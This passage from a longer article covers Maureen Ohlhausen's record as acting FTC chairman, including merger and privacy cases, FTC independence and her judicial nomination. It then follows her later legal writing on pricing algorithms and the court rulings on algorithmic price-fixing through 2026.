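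Some people on the business side disliked the idea for the opposite reason. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warned the FTC against creating an "amorphous" new category of injury, according to its *In Re* (2017). The staff published a summary of the workshop in October 2018, after Ohlhausen had left. Its examples included medical identity theft, the publication of private details and the erosion of trust, the law firm Hunton reported. The workshop gave the FTC better terms for describing the harm but did not produce an agreed way to measure it.

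### Merger enforcement

Companies planning a large merger have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If one of the agencies has serious doubts, it issues a "second request" for information, which extends the wait. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2017) and the FTC's announcements of the next two reports give the following figures for the FTC's own merger actions:

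| Fiscal year | Deals reported to both agencies | FTC actions | Consent orders | Abandoned or restructured | Litigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 22 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 21 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 5 |

These fiscal years do not match her time in charge. Fiscal 2017 began in October 2016 and includes almost four months under Ramirez, while fiscal 2018 includes five under Simons. The number of actions hardly changed, but it fell slightly relative to the number of deals, from about 1.2 for every hundred reported to about 1.0.

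Perkins Coie's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2017* (2018) highlighted declines in both second requests and challenges that year, counting the FTC and the Justice Department together. Their combined challenges fell from 47 to 39, and the Justice Department accounted for seven of that drop of eight. Second requests fell again, from 51 in 2017 to 45 in 2018, while the share that ended in a challenge rose from about 80 to 87 percent, by the National Law Review's count. These totals don't show whether the agencies were choosing their investigations better or missing harder cases.

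The drop in litigation in 2017 was smaller than it looks. The FTC sued to stop two mergers that June, and the annual count presumably lists one of them as an abandoned deal. At least three of the five cases litigated in 2018 also began under Ohlhausen. The FTC later credited her with targeting 32 mergers and settling 19 of those cases, but those figures cover fifteen months and may use a looser definition than the annual reports do.

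The first of the June 2017 suits sought to block the merger of DraftKings and FanDuel, which ran paid fantasy sports contests lasting a day or a week. The FTC said the merged company would control more than 90 percent of the US market. That figure depended on excluding season-long fantasy leagues, which the FTC did not think customers saw as a real substitute. The companies abandoned the merger soon afterwards, so no judge ruled on whether those leagues belonged in the market.

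The other suit concerned doctors in Bismarck, North Dakota, where Sanford Health wanted to buy Mid Dakota Clinic. The deal would have given Sanford more than 80 percent of the local market in three kinds of medical care and the entire market in general surgery. Sanford argued that the state's dominant insurer was strong enough to resist any price increase. A federal judge rejected this argument and blocked the deal in December 2017, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019.

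Both were mergers of close competitors with very high market shares, which require the least prediction from an enforcer. A better test of Ohlhausen's caution was the FTC's March 2018 complaint against CDK Global, a leading seller of software to car dealers. CDK was trying to buy Auto/Mate, a much smaller company, and the FTC argued that Auto/Mate would become a more serious competitor if it stayed independent. Ohlhausen was evidently willing to act on a forecast when she thought the evidence supported it.

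### Amazon and Whole Foods

The FTC's most criticised decision of the period was to allow Amazon to buy the grocery chain Whole Foods for $13.7 billion. Amazon announced the deal in June 2017. In August the FTC closed its investigation without a second request or any conditions, and its short statement did not explain why.

Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods was easy to approve by the usual tests. Amazon sold relatively few groceries, Whole Foods had a small share of national sales, and shoppers had plenty of other supermarkets. Lina Khan, then at the think tank New America, thought those tests missed the danger. She argued in the *New York Times* that the purchase would add shops and delivery points to a company that already controlled much of online commerce, and that Amazon's advantages in one business would help it dominate others.

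Khan was making the sort of prediction that Ohlhausen thought regulators made badly. The later evidence is limited. When the FTC under Khan sued Amazon in 2023, it based the case on Amazon's online store and its treatment of sellers, and did not try to undo the grocery deal. That suggests the purchase was not central to the harm Khan saw, but does not show that it was harmless. Ohlhausen had complained for years that companies lacked guidance, yet she missed a chance to provide some. A few pages on why this deal was lawful would have helped the next large company buying into a new market.

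### Uber, Lenovo and the charge of weak remedies

The FTC counted 20 privacy and data security actions during her leadership. Two of the best known, both from late summer 2017, show what the agency could and could not get from a company.

Uber had promised to monitor its employees' access to riders' personal data, but the FTC said it had largely stopped doing so within a year. Uber had also promised to store data securely, but in 2014 an intruder used a key that an Uber engineer had posted online to access more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. Uber paid nothing but agreed to set up a privacy programme and submit to outside audits for twenty years.

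Three months later Uber revealed a second breach. In late 2016, while the FTC was investigating the first, intruders had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber had paid them $100,000 and told neither the public nor the FTC. The agency withdrew its settlement and in April 2018 announced a stricter one, which again required no payment but allowed civil penalties if Uber failed to report certain future breaches. That September the states, using their own laws, obtained $148 million from Uber over the concealed breach.

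Lenovo had sold laptops with a preinstalled program that inserted advertisements into web pages. The program did this by intercepting supposedly secure connections, including those to banks, in a way that attackers could exploit. The FTC charged Lenovo with both deception and unfairness. Lenovo had to get customers' consent before installing such software and run a security programme with outside audits. The only payment, $3.5 million, again went to the states.

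McSweeny voted for the Lenovo settlement but wanted another deception charge because the company had not told buyers how the program would disrupt their browsing. Ohlhausen thought the disruption might have irritated people, but she did not consider Lenovo's silence about it deceptive. This is one of the few public examples of her restraint narrowing a case, though the core charges remained.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Critics of its privacy work have long said that a company can break its word once and face only audits. Uber's $148 million payment to the states makes that criticism look strong, though much of it applies to the law itself. The agency's leverage comes from its orders, because violating one can be very expensive. In March 2018, with Ohlhausen still in charge, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook, which was already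 under a 2012 order. That investigation ended in 2019 with a $5 billion penalty.

Ohlhausen argued in her defence that the FTC did most good by concentrating on substantial injury, actual or likely, and that it had stayed busy doing so. The agency reported more than 138 consumer protection matters during her leadership and about $300 million paid directly to 3.7 million people, or roughly $80 each. It also cited more than $6 billion in refunds through programmes it supported, though much of that probably came from cases begun under her predecessors. These figures are respectable and do not suggest a collapse in enforcement, but without comparable figures for earlier years they are not evidence of an increase.

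### Independence from the president

Her relations with the White House also drew criticism. In 2017 she said she had looked to Trump's book *The Art of the Deal* for ideas about leading the FTC. She reportedly told the *Wall Street Journal* that her agenda could advance the president's. When a Politico reporter pointed out that the FTC was supposed to be independent, she said she was "not concerned about the independence of the FTC".

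Senators asked about the remark in May 2018. Ohlhausen wrote that she had meant she did not expect political interference, because she had never encountered any at the agency under several administrations, and not that independence was unimportant. She also distinguished between sharing a president's priorities and taking his instructions. Robert Pitofsky, a Democratic chairman, had appeared at the White House with President Clinton to announce a study of violent entertainment, and Ramirez had pursued for-profit schools when the Obama administration was concerned about them. Ohlhausen considered it improper to let the White House influence a decision about whether a company had broken the law.

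That is a sensible distinction, and nobody produced an example of her violating it. But her confidence rested on past experience and on what she called the FTC's "bipartisan leadership". It also rested, whether or not she was thinking of it, on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the rule that a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

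In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of those grounds. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges cases and sues in federal court under about 80 statutes, and the majority considered all of that executive work. The 1935 decision had described the agency as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Roberts thought later cases had undermined most of that reasoning, and the majority overruled what remained. Slaughter argued that Congress had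 relied on the old rule when it designed agencies free of presidential control. The majority answered that this freedom was the problem, and that agencies outside the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented.

Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) described the decision as a major expansion of presidential control. The decision removed the legal protection behind Ohlhausen's assurance, though it does not show that anyone interfered with the FTC in 2017. Commissioners now vote on large mergers and judge cases knowing that the president can dismiss them over the result.

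### The judicial nomination

By the time Ohlhausen answered those questions, Trump had nominated her to the Court of Federal Claims, where she had clerked after law school. He made the nomination in January 2018. The court's judges serve fifteen-year terms and decide cases without juries.

Democrats on the Judiciary Committee focused on her questionnaire answer of "None" to how many cases she had tried to a verdict or final decision. Senator Dianne Feinstein asked how often she had appeared in federal court for a client, and Senator Dick Durbin asked whether people who had never tried a case should become federal judges.

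Ohlhausen conceded that she had never argued a motion or taken part in a hearing for a client, though she had filed five briefs for the FTC in cases where it was not a party. But she cited her 27 years as a lawyer and her work as a commissioner, which included supervising hundreds of cases, ruling on dozens of motions and writing opinions that appeals courts had upheld. She noted that the American Bar Association gives credit for service at an administrative agency when it rates other judicial nominees. Her answer was good on legal judgement but weaker on running a trial, because commissioners normally work from a written record compiled by others.

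Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked Ohlhausen whether she would bring regulatory humility to the bench. She said she would not, because it was advice for legislators and regulators, and a judge's job was to apply the rules they had made.

The committee approved her nomination on June 7, 2018, by 11 votes to 10, but the full Senate never voted on it. Her FTC term ended on September 25. In December she withdrew and announced that she was joining the law firm Baker Botts. She said she had started looking for work once it became clear that the Senate was unlikely to confirm her before her term ended.

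## Private practice since 2019 and her argument about pricing algorithms

In January 2019, a month after withdrawing her judicial nomination, Ohlhausen joined the law firm Baker Botts as a partner and co-chair of its antitrust practice. She left on January 5, 2024 for Wilson Sonsini, a Silicon Valley firm. Its big clients have included Alphabet and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech in Spotlight as Ex-FTC Head Joins Silicon Valley Firm* (2024). She now co-chairs Wilson Sonsini's antitrust practice, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' biography *Maureen K. Ohlhausen*. She was still contributing to the firm's advice to clients in August 2026.

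When she joined Wilson Sonsini, the firm announced that she had advised companies in technology, retail, telecommunications, social media and life sciences, but did not name them. Much of her work consists of merger reviews and government investigations, which are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell what she has argued for a particular company.

In December 2019 she testified before the Senate Commerce Committee for the 21st Century Privacy Coalition, a group of telecommunications companies that she co-chaired. She asked for a single national privacy law that the FTC would enforce and that would override state privacy laws. At the FTC she had been wary of general rules, but she had also wanted companies to know in advance what the agency expected, and a statute would give them that notice. It would also spare the coalition's members from following different laws in different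 states.

At Wilson Sonsini, she co-wrote alerts in July 2025 on the White House's AI Action Plan and on a New York law requiring sellers to disclose personalised pricing. She has written at greater length about software that sets prices for competing companies, a subject she first took up as Acting Chairman.

### Three gas stations and a guy named Bob

A pricing algorithm is a set of instructions for choosing a price. It can be as simple as "charge 1 percent less than the cheapest competitor", or adjust itself as it learns from sales. By 2017 some lawyers and economists feared that such software would help companies keep prices high in ways antitrust law could not reach. In a speech on May 23, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, Ohlhausen (2017) called some of these fears "a bit alarmist".

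She started with an example without computers. In a desert town in 1970, three gas stations stand around the only stoplight, with no other gas for 150 miles. All three charge the same price. At six o'clock one Monday morning, one owner climbs a ladder and raises the price on his sign by five cents a gallon. At ten he lowers it back. He does this every Monday and never discusses prices with the other owners. Eventually they may decide to copy him, and the whole town pays five cents a gallon more.

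This is tacit coordination, in which rivals keep prices high by watching and following one another without any agreement. It is lawful in the US. Ohlhausen defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that a court cannot sensibly order a station owner to ignore a rival's price sign across the road, and would end up regulating prices if it tried. The law instead works indirectly, by blocking mergers that would leave too few competitors and banning price agreements and exchanges of sensitive private information.

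She also thought tacit coordination usually broke down on its own. The three stations can coordinate because they sell the same product in small, frequent transactions and can see each other's prices. If one of them could offer secret discounts, it would have a strong reason to do so.

Next she imagined an owner who could not read the other signs from his office and bought binoculars. The binoculars stood for an algorithm that one company uses to follow the market and adjust its own prices. Binoculars make tacit coordination easier, and she thought the FTC should consider that when it reviewed mergers, but she saw no reason to ban them.

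Algorithms might also let competitors conspire by sending signals that only other algorithms would notice. Ohlhausen compared this with a 1993 case in which the Justice Department pursued airlines for signalling fares to one another through a shared online reservation system. Neither the department nor the court had much trouble applying the law, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal whether the parties use telephone calls, algorithms or Morse code.

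She conceded that such agreements could be hard to detect. But the Justice Department offers leniency to conspirators who confess early, and it had imposed about $11 billion in criminal price-fixing fines since 1997. That figure is weaker evidence than she suggested, because it covers only the cartels the department caught and doesn't show how many it missed.

Her last example has mattered most in court. Several competitors hire the same company to set their prices and give it confidential information about their pricing strategies. The company can then pick prices that suit the whole group, even though the competitors have never spoken to each other. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an unlawful agreement among competitors that runs through a common intermediary. Ohlhausen told her audience to replace "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect everyone's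 pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

The Bob test fits Ohlhausen's belief in regulatory humility because an agency can apply it without predicting how the technology will develop. But the test assumes that a lawful act is still the same act when a machine does it much faster than a person.

### Coordination without an agreement

Terrell McSweeny, then the FTC's only other commissioner, had questioned that assumption in Oxford the day before. In *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, McSweeny (2017) agreed that the law already covered competitors who used algorithms to carry out a price-fixing agreement, though she thought the software might make such schemes more common and harder to detect. She was also worried about companies that never made an agreement.

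She argued that competition survives in many markets because people are bad at tacit coordination. All the sellers would earn more if they kept prices up, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose a gas station sells 1,000 gallons a day at a profit of 20 cents a gallon, or $200. If it cuts its price by five cents and doubles its sales until the others respond, its daily profit rises to $300. Once they match the cut, its sales fall back to 1,000 gallons and its profit falls to $150. The cut is tempting if the others take a week to notice, but if their software responds within seconds, the station gains almost nothing and will probably leave its price alone.

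McSweeny acknowledged that the evidence was still mostly theoretical. She cited an economic model by Bruno Salcedo in which algorithms that could decode one another reached nearly monopolistic prices. She also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report on a Danish company that adopted pricing software during a long price war among gas stations. In a pilot study, its stations with the software earned margins 5 percent higher on average. She noted that the software might have raised margins simply by charging more to customers who were less sensitive to price.

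The two commissioners were closer on policy than their tone suggested. Neither wanted to ban pricing algorithms, and both looked to merger review. McSweeny wanted tougher review if research showed that algorithms made coordination easier, and she expected the FTC to need more technologists. But merger review cannot help a town that already has only three gas stations. Ohlhausen accepted that limit because she thought any direct remedy would be worse, and McSweeny did not propose a direct remedy.

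### The 2024 essay and RealPage

Ohlhausen returned to the subject as a private lawyer in *What About Bob?* (Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen, 2024). Taylor Owings, a former Justice Department official, had moved to Wilson Sonsini at the same time as Ohlhausen, and Cora Allen also practised there. *What About Bob?* argued that courts were still following the Bob test while the Justice Department, the FTC and private plaintiffs pressed for stricter treatment of algorithms. It advised companies to consider whether users of a pricing tool keep independent discretion over their prices, whether the tool uses non-public data, and whether it can manipulate the market in order to learn.

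Much of the essay concerned RealPage, which sells software to landlords. The software collects private information about rents and vacancies and uses it to recommend a rent for each apartment. Tenants sued in 2022, alleging that competing landlords were using RealPage to fix rents. A footnote disclosed that Wilson Sonsini represented one of the defendants. The authors' reading of the case therefore matched the interests of their firm's client, which is a reason to check it against the rulings.

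The tenants wanted the court to treat the scheme as illegal "per se", as it would an ordinary price-fixing cartel. They would then not have had to prove that it harmed competition. The judge refused, partly because the tenants wrote in their complaint that landlords departed from the recommended rent as much as 10–20 percent of the time. They also alleged that RealPage monitored landlords closely, but the judge saw no allegation that the company could punish those who disobeyed, for example by expelling them. On these facts, the landlords had not given up all control of their pricing.

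The Justice Department had argued that this discretion should not matter. Competitors may not agree on list prices even if they later give discounts, because the agreement changes the starting point. Suppose a landlord acting alone would charge $1,900 a month and the software recommends $2,000. If the landlord overrides the recommendation and charges $1,950, the tenant still pays $50 more. How often landlords override the recommendations therefore does not show how much the recommendations raised rents.

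Ohlhausen and her colleagues preferred a comparison with manufacturers, which may legally suggest retail prices as long as shops remain free to ignore them. The comparison helps show that a suggestion is not automatically an agreement. It is less useful for deciding what competing landlords have agreed among themselves, and she and her colleagues acknowledged that the manufacturer cases involved companies at different levels of a supply chain.

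The RealPage tenants did better with their argument about data. They alleged that the software mixed competitors' confidential information in a "melting pot" and based its recommendations on the result. The judge thought this could amount to an unlawful exchange and let part of the case proceed. In *Gibson*, a similar case about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, the plaintiffs had not clearly alleged that one hotel's private data affected the prices recommended to another. They later added that the software had learned from all the hotels' data over time. This did not persuade that judge, who accepted a comparison, very close to the Bob test, between the software and a lawyer who gains experience from each client without revealing any client's secrets.

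### The rulings since the essay

The case law soon became less favourable to the essay's emphasis on discretion. In December 2024 a federal judge in Washington State allowed the tenants in *Duffy v. Yardi* to proceed with a claim of per se price fixing. They alleged that ten landlords had shared private data with Yardi, another supplier of rental software. Holland & Knight (2024) described the ruling as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) reported an apparent split among the lower courts.

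In *Gibson*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025, reasoning that the hotels' software licences did not restrain anyone's pricing because the hotels could ignore the recommendations. The judges did not decide whether the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, because the plaintiffs had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

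Yardi had won a related case in California state court in October 2025. *Mach v. Yardi* was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to be decided on the evidence before trial, according to the blog Inside Class Actions, and the decisive evidence was about how the software worked. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* says the court concluded that the software did not mix different customers' private data. Yardi then relied on the same source-code evidence in the federal case, LexBlog reported.

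This suggests Ohlhausen and her co-authors were right to pay attention to data. It also shows that the Bob test can be hard to apply in practice. A court can ask a human intermediary whose secrets he used, but it may need an algorithm's code to find out what the algorithm does, and plaintiffs rarely see that code before they sue.

That difficulty was central to the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the most important ruling so far for Ohlhausen's position. Hotel guests in Atlantic City had sued several casino-hotels over Cendyn's Rainmaker, the same software as in *Gibson*. A lower court dismissed the complaint because it saw no agreement connecting the hotels, but the appeals court revived it on July 29, 2026. The judges quoted Ohlhausen's 2017 remark that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with using such tools in business, then explained why the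 guests might still have a case.

The guests alleged that Rainmaker combined the hotels' current, private prices and occupancy figures to recommend a rate to each hotel, and that the hotels accepted its recommendations 90 percent of the time. Room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell, according to Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026). This was unusual for casinos, which make most of their money from gambling and had long used cheap rooms to attract guests. The court thought a hotel would accept more empty rooms only if it expected its competitors not to undercut it. It also refused to require the guests to explain how Cendyn's private software worked before they could obtain evidence about it.

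The hotels argued that they could always override the software. The judges replied that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they do not always stick to the agreement. In the RealPage case, landlords who followed the software at least 80 percent of the time had apparently kept enough independence to avoid the per se rule. In the Atlantic City case, following it 90 percent of the time helped support an inference of conspiracy. The courts disagreed about what the freedom to override the software proves, and the gap between the two figures is too small to explain the different results.

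The ruling fits the 2017 speech better than the 2024 essay. A man who collected private figures from every casino and then told each what to charge would plainly fail the Bob test, and Ohlhausen made no exception for casinos sometimes ignoring him. The guests still have to prove their allegations, and evidence like Yardi's could defeat their case.

Five days later Wilson Sonsini sent clients an alert on the decision, with Ohlhausen among its four contributors. It listed a recommended price as a risk factor, "even if only a 'starting' price", along with the use of confidential or current data, pressure to adopt the recommendation, and tools available only to sellers. In 2024 she and her co-authors had stressed that most courts wanted more than a non-binding recommendation. The alert also said that no single factor establishes liability, which was consistent with the earlier view, but its advice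 was noticeably more cautious.

### The RealPage settlement and new state laws

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, as the essay was going to press, and proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage could continue selling pricing software but would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Any private data used to train its models would have to be at least twelve months old. These terms are close to what the Bob test would require, because they restrict the pooling of confidential information rather than the use of algorithms. The settlement would not decide whether RealPage's earlier conduct was illegal.

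State legislators went further. In 2025, California passed a law on pricing algorithms shared by two or more companies. Among other things, it prohibits coercing a business into adopting a recommended price. New York restricted the use of such software for setting residential rents. RealPage asked a court to block the New York law, and the request was still pending in January 2026, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*.

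In 2017 Ohlhausen saw no need for new rules on pricing algorithms. The legislators evidently disagreed, at least about shared algorithms. Their laws give companies a published statement of what they may not do, which she had often asked the FTC to provide, but banning a type of software also risks prohibiting harmless uses.

### Algorithms that need no Bob

Shared software is the easier problem because there is an intermediary to investigate. The third risk factor in the 2024 essay was algorithms that learn to avoid competition without being instructed to. Ohlhausen and her colleagues found no court decisions on such algorithms. They cited a 2023 report in which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found no conclusive evidence that they were a significant problem in practice.

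Economists had already found in simulations that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment in which such programs competed in a simple artificial market. Each started with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error which prices earned more. The programs could not communicate, yet they usually settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market far simpler than a real one, so the experiment shows that this behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

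Amazon's Project Nessie presented a more immediate challenge. In its 2023 suit, the FTC alleged that Amazon used this tool to predict when other online shops would follow a price increase, and raised its prices accordingly. The tool tracked public prices, and the FTC did not allege an agreement. It challenged Amazon's use of the tool as an unfair method of competition under Section 5.

Nessie's method resembles the station owner's use of a ladder and binoculars, so the Bob test would seem to allow it. But Ohlhausen and her co-authors wrote that the test "may reach its limit" here, because no person could watch so many prices and react so quickly. They also defended the practice on the grounds that comparing and responding to prices is essential to competition and that antitrust law had never stopped technology from improving on human methods. Still, they closed by advising businesses to ask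 whether a pricing tool does something no human could do with any amount of time and effort, a question the 2017 test had left out.
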